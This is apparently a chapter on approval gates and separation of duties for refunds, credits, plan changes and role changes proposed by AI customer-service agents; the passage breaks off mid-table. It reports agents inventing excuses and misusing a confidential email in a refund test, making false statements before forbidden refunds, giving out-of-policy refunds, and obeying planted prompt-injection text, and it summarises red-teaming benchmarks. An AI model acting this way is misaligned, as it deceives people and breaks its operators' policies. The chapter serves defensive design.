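# Approval and separation of duties for refunds, credits, plan changes, suspensions and role changes proposed by AI agents

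## Why changes to money and access need separate approval

Many companies use AI agents for customer service. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools. With the right tools, it can look up or refund an invoice, credit an account, move a customer to another plan, suspend an account or change a user's permissions. Separate approval means that the agent can request such a change, but a person or another program decides whether it happens. Banks and bookkeepers divided work this way long before they had computers, but the requests now come from a program whose behaviour depends on whatever text it receives, including text from strangers.

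### From a conversation to a lasting change

Suppose a customer of a company that sells business software by subscription writes to its support agent that a former colleague upgraded the account by mistake from the $90 monthly plan to the $400 one. She asks for a refund of the $310 difference and a return to the $90 plan. She also asks for the administrator role, since the former colleague held it.

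The model cannot issue a refund or change a role directly, because it only takes in text and produces text. The company's developers give it descriptions of certain tools, and it calls one by producing a short structured message with the name of a function and the values to fill in, such as a refund of 310 US dollars on a particular invoice. Ordinary software sends this tool call to the billing system with a credential, a secret that identifies the sender as an authorised client. The billing system does not receive the conversation. In a simple set-up, it pays the refund after checking only that the credential is valid and the invoice exists. A role change works the same way, but the call goes to the identity system, which holds the list of who may do what.

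After that, the change no longer depends on the conversation. The agent can correct a wrong sentence in its next message, but the $310 is already gone, and a new administrator keeps the role after the chat ends, until somebody notices. Any control therefore has to sit between the tool call and the system that carries it out. With a control there, the tool call is only a proposed change, meaning a change to money or access that the agent has requested but that has not yet taken effect.

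### Four ways to a wrong change

Sometimes the model makes a mistake. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the support bot of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, told a developer in April 2025 that each subscription was now limited to one device. Cursor had no such policy, and a co-founder had to correct the bot on Reddit. An agent with a refund tool can make this kind of mistake with money. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting, recounts an anecdote about a customer-service agent that IBM came across. The agent had begun to approve refunds outside policy after such refunds had brought in good reviews. The anecdote doesn't give a sum, a date or the name of the company that ran the agent, so it illustrates a kind of failure but doesn't show how common it is.

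The customer may also tell a false story, and the agent can check it only against what she says and what its tools return. A company can now also receive a false story that its customer never told, because an AI assistant acting for her made it up. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation in which the evaluation company Vals AI told six AI assistants to recover a £350 fare after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. When the bank asked for identity checks that only the passenger could complete, Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons why she couldn't, saying first that she was overseas and later that she had no reliable phone reception. Fable 5.1 wrongly blamed the late claim on her mother's illness, which it had found in a confidential email. Vals AI ran each model once, in one scenario, and Gemini identified the exercise as a test along the way,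 so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

Prompt injection is probably the least familiar of the four. A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's message, the attached invoice and the help page the agent looked up as one stretch of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from data. The agent may therefore follow a sentence in an attachment that is worded as an instruction, and call a tool that the company, and perhaps the customer, did not mean it to call. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) connects this with the confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider induces to use its authority on the outsider's behalf. Collard works for a security vendor and writes with some drama, but she is right that the harm depends on what the agent has the power to write to. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction is a much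 smaller problem if it has no access to the customer database or the treasury.

A correct password shows only that some person or program has it, so a valid login may come from someone who has stolen the account. Customers' own AI agents also make it harder to tell who is acting. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) relays an Axios report that US banks had found signs of AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Many seemed to have valid credentials from the customers themselves, while others appeared to have entered without permission.

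The billing system receives the same well-formed call with the same valid credential whether a refund is deserved or results from a misread invoice, an invented illness or a sentence planted to mislead the agent.

### Why a line in the prompt is not a control

The simplest remedy is to write rules such as "do not refund more than $100" or "do not grant the administrator role" into the prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. These rules are worth having because they can make mistakes rarer, but they don't limit what the agent is able to do. Its credential still works, the refund function still accepts $310, and the rule is only one piece of the text that shapes the model's output. Some of that text may come from someone who wants the agent to break the rule. The Blaze mentions, in one sentence and without detail, a Cursor agent that deleted a company's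 database in 2026 despite rules against destructive acts.

A rule in a prompt can help prevent mistakes, but it does not provide security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) observes that systems with no real protection often have many features that prevent mistakes. These features may work well enough that any breach is probably deliberate, but the paper says it would still be wrong to claim that such a system provides any security.

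A control has to work no matter what text the model produces. If the agent has no refund tool, no conversation can end in a refund. A policy gate is software outside the agent that allows a proposed change, sends it for approval or refuses it. If every refund has to pass through this gate, a conversation can only produce a request for one. Regulators have begun to ask for something similar. PYMNTS notes that FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, told firms in its 2026 oversight report to develop procedures for agents that may act beyond what the user intended.

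### Two promises and a password reset

The best-known case about a company's chatbot and a refund is a small one. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, stated on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

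In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt CA$812.02. This covered the $650.88 difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt had paid for two flights and the bereavement price of $979.48, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not establish whether a language model was involved.

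A case from a British shop in February 2026 is based on the owner's own Reddit post. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, a customer talked the shop's chatbot into a 25% discount and then into 80%, placed an order of more than £8,000, and threatened to go to small claims court when the owner tried to cancel. Vedomosti's *Искусственная помощь* (2026) reports that the chatbot had worked nights for six months without trouble, and that the owner eventually cancelled the order and returned the 20% the customer had paid. According to Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, the chatbot was only meant to answer questions, and the discount code it produced did not exist in the shop's system.

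Both chatbots made promises, but neither changed anything in a billing system. An approval step in front of the billing system would not have stopped them from making those promises. It can only prevent a promise from becoming a payment before someone has reviewed it. In the shop, the owner did that review afterward, when he woke up.

How far the promise itself binds the company is a matter of dispute. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that businesses should be liable for what their chatbots promise, since they choose to deploy them and can monitor them, whereas a customer has no way to tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* is more guarded. A wrong answer does not always amend a contract, on this view, but the chatbot's lack of authority does not settle whether the customer reasonably relied on it, or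 whether the company must investigate and put things right. On either view it is prudent for an agent to describe a refund as requested, and never as granted, until the executor has made it. (The executor is the service that holds the credentials and makes the change.)

The better documented case from 2026 concerns access. Instagram had an AI-assisted recovery tool that would email a password-reset link on request to people locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the system failed to check whether the address a person gave matched the one on the account. It therefore sent reset links to strangers, who could then log in as the owner. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, citing a filing in Maine, reports that the breach affected 20,225 people, and that it began on 17 April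 and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta warned that its count of 37 users in Nebraska was an upper bound, because the rightful owners may have requested some of the resets.

Gizmodo described hackers tricking a chatbot, while Meta says the tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code. The difference hardly matters for designing a control, because the link should not have gone out whatever anyone typed. A check outside the conversation that compared two email addresses would have stopped it. The strangers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

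### Two keys, and some terms that people confuse

Requiring a second party to agree is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They called it separation of privilege and credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it applied to computers. A lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can keep the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. The phrase also fits AI agents, because a model's error is an accident, and false stories, planted instructions and stolen logins are deceptions.

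Two of the other principles also apply to agents. Least privilege means that every program has only the permissions its job requires, which is a reason not to give a support agent the billing system's full credential. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access is authorized, including during maintenance and recovery, and Meta's missing check was on a recovery path.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about stored information in general. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney wrote about business data in particular. They argued that research on data security had served the defence establishment, which mainly wants to keep secrets, and had neglected integrity, which businesses need. Integrity is the assurance that nobody alters records improperly. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information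 Systems*, from a meeting in October of that year, lists the elements of their proposed policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction lets people alter data only through procedures that keep the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires every sum to be entered twice. The audit trail is the record from which an outsider can later reconstruct what happened.

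From these texts come several pairs of terms that are easy to run together.

A permission is a standing grant that covers the kinds of change a person or an agent may make or request. An approval applies to one change on one occasion. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary makes this distinction by listing, alongside "permission", the term "prescript", a rule that must be followed before access and that gives a person the opportunity to judge whether the access is needed. The support agent may have permission to propose refunds on any account, but an approver must still decide whether this $310 should go back to this customer. The approver is the person or, in some designs, the program that accepts or refuses a proposed change.

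Step-up authentication and step-up approval both interrupt a risky act, and product descriptions can blur the difference between them. Step-up authentication requires stronger proof of identity from a person at that moment, such as a tap on a security key. Step-up approval requires an additional approval for one risky change, on top of the permissions the agent already has. A customer who taps her key gives good evidence that the login is hers, but not that she should be the administrator. Conversely, an approver can agree to a sensible change for an impostor.

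Separation of duties means that nobody controls every stage of a sensitive change. *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*, a control from the US standards institute NIST that Open Security Architecture reproduces, says that no user should have enough authority to commit fraud alone. In one of its examples, the staff who administer access rights do not also administer the audit functions. Two-person control is a narrower rule that requires two people to agree before a change takes effect. Two supervisors who both sign a refund satisfy that rule, but their duties are not separate if one of them also holds the executor's credentials and can edit the log. Conversely, duties can be separated with only one person involved, when an agent proposes a refund, an employee independent of the agent's side of the work approves it, and a service pays it.

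### The request without a price

The customer's message contains three requests and one explanation, and a hurried reader will treat it all as a billing matter. The refund risks a one-time loss of $310, and a thief gains little if the money goes back to the card used for the payment. A wrong plan change costs the company $310 a month until somebody reverses it. Dollar limits can address both risks. The administrator role has no dollar amount, so those limits would not stop it.

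Making someone an administrator is more dangerous than issuing a refund because a new administrator can change the rules about who has access. An administrator can typically invite and remove users, replace the payment card, export the data and appear entitled to request the next refund. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the point with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a certain file, one must check whether he has access today, whether he may change the rule about who has access, whether he may change who may change that rule, and so on.

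Now suppose the writer is a thief using an ordinary user's stolen login. Every part of the message is still plausible. The colleague's departure explains why the previous administrator cannot confirm anything. The upgrade is real, and any user who can open the invoices can see it. The modest, well-founded refund request makes the writer look careful with her company's money. An honest user and a thief could send the same message word for word, so a better model could not tell them apart, and neither could a human reviewer who sees only the chat.

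The evidence has to come from outside the conversation, from a source that was on the account before the customer made the request, such as another administrator or the billing contact. In Meta's case, the address on file would have served this purpose. Refusing outright would also be wrong, because the customer may well be telling the truth, and her company would then own an account that nobody can manage. The request should be split into three proposed changes, each with its own decision, so that a good case for the refund does not also get the role change approved.

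### The path of a change

Each of the three then goes through the same stages: propose, check, approve, execute, record.

The agent proposes a change by stating exactly what should be done, without doing it. For the refund, it gives the account, the invoice, the amount and the card that is to receive the money. The policy gate then checks the proposal against the company's rules, using facts from the billing and identity systems, never from the agent's summary. It checks whether and when the plan went from $90 to $400, who made the upgrade, whether that user still has a login, and what role the person who wrote in holds now.

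Fortune (2026) describes the same arrangement for shopping agents, with the check made when the money moves. The retailer compares the purchase with a signed record of what the customer authorised, and a prohibition on buying stops the sale even if the agent has broader access to the account. For a bank transfer, the check could trigger a new confirmation.

If the rules require approval, the change waits. The refund and the return to the $90 plan may need no approval, or approval from one employee, depending on the company's limits. The role change needs both an approver and the evidence from outside the chat. The executor acts only once it has both. It uses a credential that the agent never holds and makes only the change that the approver saw.

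In the last step of Fortune's example, the retailer records the agent, a reference for the task, the rule, the time, the decision and the outcome. Refusals need to be recorded as much as payments do. If the company refuses the role change on Monday and someone tells the same story in a new conversation on Tuesday, the agent may not remember the first attempt, and the gate can take it into account only if it was recorded.

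## Setting limits for refunds, credits and plan changes

A policy gate that treats large changes more strictly than small ones needs the size of each change, which the tool call often doesn't contain.

### What a change is worth

A refund costs the company the amount refunded, which is $310 for the customer in the example. The gate can read this figure directly from the proposed change.

To value a plan change, the gate has to look up both prices and the remaining term in the billing system. If her company had committed to the $400 plan and had twelve months left, a move to the $90 plan would reduce the vendor's revenue by $310 a month, or $3,720 in total. No money moves on the day of the change, and the tool call may contain only an account and a plan name, so a gate that looks for dollar amounts would let it through. If the account runs from month to month, the customer could leave anyway,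 so the vendor gives up little more than one month's difference. Discounts are valued the same way, so 20% off the $400 plan for a year is worth $960.

Face value is the safer measure of a credit. A $90 credit may cost the company less than $90, since another month of software is cheap to supply, but that cost is hard to calculate, and it jumps if the customer can spend the credit on something the company has to buy. For credits that aren't in dollars, such as ten free user seats or a million extra database queries, the gate should use the list price. Credits also add to whatever the customer receives by other routes. An agent that refunds $310 and then credits $310 for the same mistake has given away $620, even though each change looks correct on its own.

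Some policies set the amount by formula. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for testing customer-service agents, includes an airline policy that does this for compensation. A customer who complains about a cancelled flight can receive a certificate for $100 per passenger, but only if she has silver or gold status, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. A flat limit of $100 would hold up the $400 certificate for a qualifying family of four, while a limit of $400 would let someone travelling alone collect four times what the policy allows. Where a formula exists, the gate should calculate the amount itself and compare it with the amount the agent proposed.

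### Allow, approve or refuse

The gate should refuse only a short list of changes that no legitimate case requires. The clearest example is a refund larger than what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which checks whether customer-service agents break constraints, counts such refunds as violations, along with credits of the wrong value.

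An approver must not be able to override a refusal. If a supervisor can approve a refund of more than the customer paid, that limit is only an ordinary review threshold, and it fails as soon as someone talks a supervisor into an exception. A refusal that nobody can lift also protects supervisors, because there is no point in pressing them for something they cannot grant. The gate should therefore check its refusals first and never request approval for a change it would refuse anyway.

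Strict limits can block legitimate refunds. For example, if a company allows refunds only to the card that made the payment, an honest customer whose card no longer exists can't be refunded under that rule. The company needs a separate procedure for such cases, run by staff, that the agent can't use. If these cases keep occurring, the rule is wrong, and the company should change it through a process with its own approval. The agent can then propose the refund again under the new rule.

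### When review pays for itself

Human review is expensive enough that no company will want it for every $5 credit. If an employee costs $40 an hour and spends six minutes on a request, each review costs $4. In return, the company gets a chance to stop a wrong change. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed change is wrong, *c* the share of wrong changes that the reviewer catches, *A* the amount and *R* the cost of one review. On average a review saves *p* × *c* × *A*, so it pays when

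*p* × *c* × *A* > *R*, or *A* > *R* / (*p* × *c*).

With an error probability of 2%, a catch rate of 60% and a cost of $4 per review, the threshold is 4 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $333. Reviewing a hundred refunds of $333 would cost $400. On average, two would be wrong and the reviewer would catch 1.2 of them, saving about $400.

On these numbers, the $310 refund goes through without review, because a review would save $3.72 on average and cost $4. The $3,720 plan change goes to an approver, because a review would save about $45.

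The threshold is sensitive to its inputs. If hurried reviewers catch only 30% of wrong changes, it doubles to $667, because poor review is worth paying for only when large sums are at stake. The formula also leaves out good requests that reviewers wrongly turn down. If they turn down one good request in a hundred, and each loses $100 in business, the average review costs almost a dollar more and the threshold rises from about $333 to about $415.

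The amount in the formula should be what the company would actually lose. The company can withdraw an unspent credit, but a refund is hard to get back. A wrong plan change costs $620 instead of $3,720 if somebody notices it after two months, but a company should rely on the smaller figure only if somebody checks the invoices every two months.

### How often agents get it wrong

The error probability is the hardest of these numbers to find. Much of the published evidence comes from τ-bench and its successors. In these tests, a language model plays the customer, the agent has a written policy and tools connected to a database, and the agent passes or fails based on the final state of the database.

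Scores on the older tasks are now high. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), an aggregator's ranking, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% in August 2026. Some of the failures are changes that the agent should have made and didn't, rather than wrongful refunds. Some successes mean very little. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses, so a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, adds that the original still contains unsolvable tasks despite revisions.

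*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) checked 894 changes in published τ²-bench airline runs by four models from 2025 against the policy and the database. The policy forbade 227 of them, about one in four. The share ranged from 12% for o4-mini to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

One of their examples resembles the refund in this chapter's running case. A simulated customer with silver status wanted to cancel a flight and expected a full refund, which the policy allows within 24 hours of booking. The agent looked up the reservation, which dated from 12 May, and told the customer on 15 May that she had booked within the last 24 hours. It then cancelled the flight and refunded $490. The airline's software did not check the rule, although it only needed to compare two dates. The agents made false statements of this kind before 60 of the 227 forbidden changes and before none of the 667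 permitted ones. An approver who reads only the agent's explanation would therefore be relying on the least reliable part of the request.

A company should not put 25% into the formula, which would lower the threshold to about $27, because the models are more than a year old and the tasks contain far more traps than an ordinary day's mail. When Fayyazi and colleagues ran three newer open models on 20 of the airline tasks, Qwen3.8 broke no rules, Gemma 4 broke at least one in at most 10% of conversations, and the small model gpt-oss did in 20% to 35%, depending on the set-up. Two thirds of gpt-oss's wrongful cancellations concerned reservations it had never looked up. When the researchers showed the agents whether the policy allowed each change, the agents acted against the policy in only one of 95 cases. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason for the gate to return its decision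 to the agent before the agent answers the customer.

Rules are harder to follow when the agent first has to find them. The banking test in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) spreads its policies and procedures over 698 documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best published models completed about 25% of these tasks on a single try, and about 40% when given the relevant documents. The failed tasks again include failures of every kind, but a company whose refund policy is scattered over old help pages should expect errors and write the rule into the gate.

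In some tests, agents make unsupported promises more often than they act against policy. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports that five of its 19 models acted against policy, in a total of 13 runs, and that 93 runs contained unsupported promises. One model told a customer that the finance department had approved a full refund.

An agent can also make an expensive change without breaking any rule. *XYEval* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted purple T-shirts in place of blue ones and then suggested cancelling the order instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed without asking whether cancelling would get her what she wanted, and confirmed a refund of $2,772.44. No eligibility check would have caught this, but a review threshold of $333 would have.

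### Customers who push

An agent is more likely to make an error when the customer is trying to cause one. Nakash, Kour and colleagues tested agents on 20 airline requests that the policy forbade (*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, 2025). Simulated customers who just asked got what they wanted from GPT-4o in 42.5% of attempts, and those who used a strategy did in 70%. The chance that at least one of three strategic attempts succeeded was 83.8%. GPT-4o is an old model, but repeated attempts matter for any agent that is sometimes wrong. If the approval gate keeps no record of refusals, each customer can try as many times as they like.

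Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models with 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of customer service and found airline support the most vulnerable. The models had no tools and replied only once to each message, so the result covers only what agents say they will do.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test. It used a simulated shop with 33 tools and a written policy, and GPT-5.6 Sol played customers who wanted something the policy explicitly prohibited. The customers could not see the policy, and they adapted to the agent's replies. Most tests of this kind count only forbidden actions, but here an agent also failed if it resisted the forbidden request and then didn't complete a later, legitimate one. The failure rates are therefore higher than the rates of wrongful changes.

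| Agent's model | Failure rate | After an unrelated honest request | With fixed checks outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 64% | 35% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 48% | 64% | 37% |

The third column covers conversations in which the customer first asked for something ordinary, received it, and then made the forbidden request. Every model did worse in these conversations. Sending GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini the whole policy again before the second request made almost no difference. Their combined failure rate was 51.3% with the reminder and 50.4% without it. A gate has an advantage here because it can check each proposed change without considering the earlier conversation.

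The last column shows something close to a policy gate. Program code compared each proposed change with the database and blocked it if it broke a rule. In a separate check, the code blocked 21 of 23 forbidden calls and none of the permitted ones. It lowered the average failure rate from 39% to 31%. The drop was modest partly because the code had no access to the conversation, and some violations show up only there. The failure rate also counts legitimate requests left undone, which blocking bad changes doesn't fix.

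All these customers are simulated by language models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with people on the same τ-bench tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed. A company needs its own error rate to set its threshold.

### Amounts just below the line

The formula treats wrong changes as equally common at every size, which may be roughly true of honest mistakes. But people who commit fraud choose their amounts, and once they know or guess that refunds under $333 go through without review, they will ask for amounts just below that limit, such as $330.

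Suppose a company makes 100 refunds a month between $300 and $333, and two of them are wrong. If it then receives ten false claims of $330 as well, 12 of 110 are wrong, and a review in this range would save about $22 on average and cost $4. The range that the formula exempted from review is now one of the most worthwhile to check. Lowering the threshold to $250 would help only briefly, because people making false claims can ask for smaller amounts.

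It is better to review a random sample of the small changes, say one in twenty. This adds 20 cents to the average cost of a small change and means that a false claim for any amount might be reviewed. It also lets the company estimate its error rate, which it cannot learn from refunds that nobody checks. The company has to correct this estimate for the errors that reviewers miss. If they catch 60% of errors and find that 1.2% of the sample is wrong, the true rate is about 2%. A reliable estimate also takes time, because a company with 1,000 small refunds a month would sample only 50 and expect one error among them.

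The agent should not help set the threshold. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which studies how agents' memories of past cases can mislead them, includes the risk that an agent turns a history of small refunds into a general rule for saving money. In its example, the assistant recommends refunding disputes under 15 to 20 yuan without investigation. That policy may be sensible for some shops, but it encourages abuse, and a person should weigh that risk before adopting it.

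### Many small changes

A limit on the size of each change doesn't limit the number of changes. If the gate allows any credit up to $100, a customer can receive $900 through ten credits of $90. In a Shopify forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer asked for advice and planned a cap of $200 per refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and receipts for every action. A hundred refunds of $200 would stay within the cap but cost $20,000, and they wouldn't trigger the pause if each looked correct.

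A cumulative limit caps the total a customer can receive over a period. With a limit of $150 per customer per month, a first $90 credit passes but a second doesn't, because it would bring the total to $180. The total has to include refunds, credits and the value of plan changes, or a customer who has used up her credits can still get refunds. It should also cover the last 30 days rather than the calendar month, or she could receive $150 on 31 January and another $150 the next morning.

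Someone with many accounts can stay under the per-customer limit on each one. A hundred accounts with one $90 credit each cost the company $9,000. A company-wide limit of $2,000 a day would stop these credits at the 23rd. A per-agent limit can also reveal a fault in the agent itself. The agent in IBM's anecdote, which approved refunds outside policy after refunds had brought in good reviews, might have stayed within the limit for every customer.

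Changes that would exceed a cumulative limit should normally go to an approver. If the gate refused them outright, one person with a hundred accounts could use up the day's allowance early and block every honest customer for the rest of the day. Honest customers may still have to wait for approval, so someone should get an alert well before the total reaches the limit. A company can use its own history to set the limit somewhat above the total for its busiest day of legitimate changes. The limit caps how much the agents can give away before a person has to review their changes, and setting it doesn't require estimates of error rates or catch rates.

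A little evidence suggests that limiting the total matters more than capping each refund. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies ideas from insurance to agents. Each risky action uses up part of a fixed reserve, and the system stops executing such actions when the reserve runs short. In simulated refunds, losses were $302 without any cap, $287 with a fixed cap, and between $13 and $52 with reserves of up to 400. These losses also count refunds that the system wrongly denied. The figures depend on Chen's own model of what goes wrong, so the ranking is more informative than the amounts. Refunds below the fixed cap count as approved in advance and use none of the reserve, so a company using this scheme should add a separate running total for small refunds.

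### Reserving before paying

A running total can fail to enforce a limit if the gate checks one request before the previous one has been added to the total. Suppose the limit is $150, the customer's total is zero, and two $90 credits arrive at the same instant. The gate checks the second before the first has gone through, so it finds a total of zero both times and allows both credits. The customer gets $180, although each check was correct when the gate made it. This will happen even when nobody intends it, because agents can send several tool calls at once and customers can open several chats.

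The gate therefore has to reserve the amount before execution. It adds the $90 to the total and checks the result against the limit in a single step that no other request can interrupt. When the gate checks the second request, the total already includes the first $90, so the Request goes to an approver. When the executor reports that it has issued the credit, the reservation becomes permanent. If the credit fails, the gate releases the $90.

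If the executor doesn't respond, the gate cannot determine whether the customer has received the credit, so it should keep the reservation until somebody finds out. A retry of the same credit should use the same reservation.

The system also needs to reserve part of the customer's allowance for each change awaiting approval. Otherwise, ten approvers can each review a different request for the same customer and see a total of zero. However, a forgotten request then blocks part of the allowance until it expires.

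### Stripe's approval rules

The payment company Stripe has several of these controls built in. *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that interrupt a sensitive action and create a request for a reviewer. Stripe completes the action automatically if the reviewer approves it and changes nothing if the reviewer denies it. Requests expire if nobody approves them within 14 days, and users cannot approve their own requests.

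Companies can give an AI agent a special credential, which Stripe calls an agent-tagged API key, so that the rules can distinguish the agent from staff. Stripe supplies default rules for some of the actions an agent can take with this key.

| Action | Whose actions a rule can cover | Default rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Create a refund | Staff and agents | Yes |
| Cancel a subscription | Staff and agents | Yes |
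| Create a subscription | Staff and agents | No |
| Create a credit note or a customer balance transaction | Staff and agents | No |
| Create a payment intent (a request to collect a payment) | Staff and agents | No |
| Add, change or delete a bank account | Staff and agents | No |
| Invite an administrator | Staff and agents | No |
| Create, change or delete an approval rule | Staff and agents | No |
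| Create a payout, outbound payment, outbound transfer or currency conversion | Agents only | Yes |

An administrator can add conditions to a rule and join them with "and" or "or". An amount condition applies the rule only above a certain sum, so a company could require approval for refunds over $333. An actor condition limits the rule to team members or to agent-tagged keys. A rate condition applies the rule when the number of requests within a period exceeds a threshold. The administrator also chooses whether the rule requires approval or blocks the action, and names the reviewers individually or by role.

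When an agent's request triggers a rule, Stripe returns an error to the agent and automatically submits an approval request, to which the agent can attach a justification. A business with only one team member can also use the rules, but only for agents, because Stripe treats the agent's key and the account owner as separate actors.

The defaults are sensible but leave several gaps for the changes in this chapter. Credits have no default rule, so a company that lets its agent create credit notes or balance transactions has to add one, or the ten credits of $90 will pass. The list includes creating and cancelling a subscription but not changing one, so the company may also need its own control for a move from the $400 plan to the $90 plan. The rate condition counts requests, not dollars, so it could catch ten credits in an hour but can't replace a limit of $150 per customer per month.

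Stripe also allows only one active rule per action. Since each rule either requires approval or blocks the action, a company apparently cannot require approval for refunds over $333 and also block those over $2,000. The company can prevent an agent from making refunds of any size by giving it a restricted key, on which every permission starts at "None", and leaving refund permission off. To refuse refunds based on their amount, the company needs its own policy gate in front of Stripe.

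### Amazon's refund limits

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a more general tool that can serve as such a gate. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it has been generally available since 3 March 2026. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks each one against the company's rules and allows or denies it. The rules are outside the agent's code, so the security team can change them without modifying the agent.

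Companies write the rules in a language called Cedar, and refunds are one of AWS's standard examples. A rule names who may act, which tool they may use and under what conditions. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user called John may process refunds. The accompanying text limits him to "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless here but easy to make, so a company should test every limit with amounts just below, exactly at and just above it. AWS also offers to turn plain English into Cedar rules but warns that the English has to be precise.

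Stripe can hold a change until a reviewer has looked at it. AgentCore's rules can only allow or deny a change, so a company that wants approval for a $750 refund has to build that step itself, for instance with a second tool that requests the refund without issuing it. But AgentCore can govern any tool behind its gateway, including one for a plan change that isn't on Stripe's list.

The refund rule compares one number in one tool call with a fixed limit. It doesn't check the currency, so 499 passes whether it means dollars or pounds. A call that moves an account to the $90 plan has no amount for the rule to check, unless the company designs the tool to include the $3,720. The rule also keeps no running total, so a hundred refunds of $499 would each pass. The company has to keep that total in a separate service that reserves each amount before the refund tool pays it.

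## Rules for role changes and account suspensions

A refund rule can compare $310 with a limit, but a dollar limit is a poor test for role changes and suspensions. Making someone an administrator involves no immediate expense, and any later harm depends on what she does with the role. That harm may be small at a company with two users and very large at one that keeps its payroll data in the software. When a vendor suspends a customer's account, it loses $90 a month in fees, while the customer may lose the records she needs to run her business. A rule that counted only the vendor's loss would rank the suspension as less serious than her refund.

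For a role change, the gate can instead work out what the person will be able to do afterward. For a suspension, the useful facts are how many people lose access and for how long, whether the company can undo the harm, and how likely the customer is to be honest.

### What a role change adds

The agent's tool call may contain only a user's name and the name of a group, such as Quarter-End Helpers. That tells an approver almost nothing. In many identity systems a group carries roles, each role carries permissions, and one group can belong to another and inherit everything it has. The gate therefore has to follow the chain to its end and list every permission the user would hold after the change, directly or through a group. It makes the same list for the present, and the difference is what she gains:

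permissions gained = permissions after the change − permissions before it

The approver should see this difference in plain words, such as "can export all customer data", next to the name of the group.

The comparison has to cover everyone the change affects. If an agent proposes a new permission for a group with 40 members, all 40 gain it. Some systems also use groups to withhold access, so removing someone from a group can give her more permissions. Someone who can assign roles may be able to give herself any of them, so the gate should count the permission to assign roles as including every permission she could assign. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this problem with their user O'Hara.

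The company has to rank gains in access to decide which ones need approval. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes giving each tool or data source a risk score and using the highest score for the whole task. An average could hide one dangerous permission among many harmless ones. In the paper's example, an agent responding to a security incident requests permission to change a firewall rule, which scores 9.5 out of 10, and restore a database, which scores 7. The task scores 9.5, above the threshold of 8, so a person has to approve it. An agent that reads sales leads and posts a summary scores 3 and needs no approval.

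The proposal describes a design but reports no experiments, and its numbers are only illustrations. It has a language model calculate the score and estimate its own uncertainty, and Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that planted instructions could manipulate the result. A gate for role changes can avoid this by using ordinary code to look up a fixed score for each permission in a table and take the highest. But scoring permissions individually cannot show that two modest permissions are dangerous together.

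### When a requester becomes an approver

Dana works on the vendor's support team and may request refunds. At the end of the quarter, the finance team falls behind, and a colleague asks the agent that handles staff access to add Dana to the Quarter-End Helpers group. Someone once made that group a member of Finance Leads, which has the refund reviewer role.

| | Before | After |
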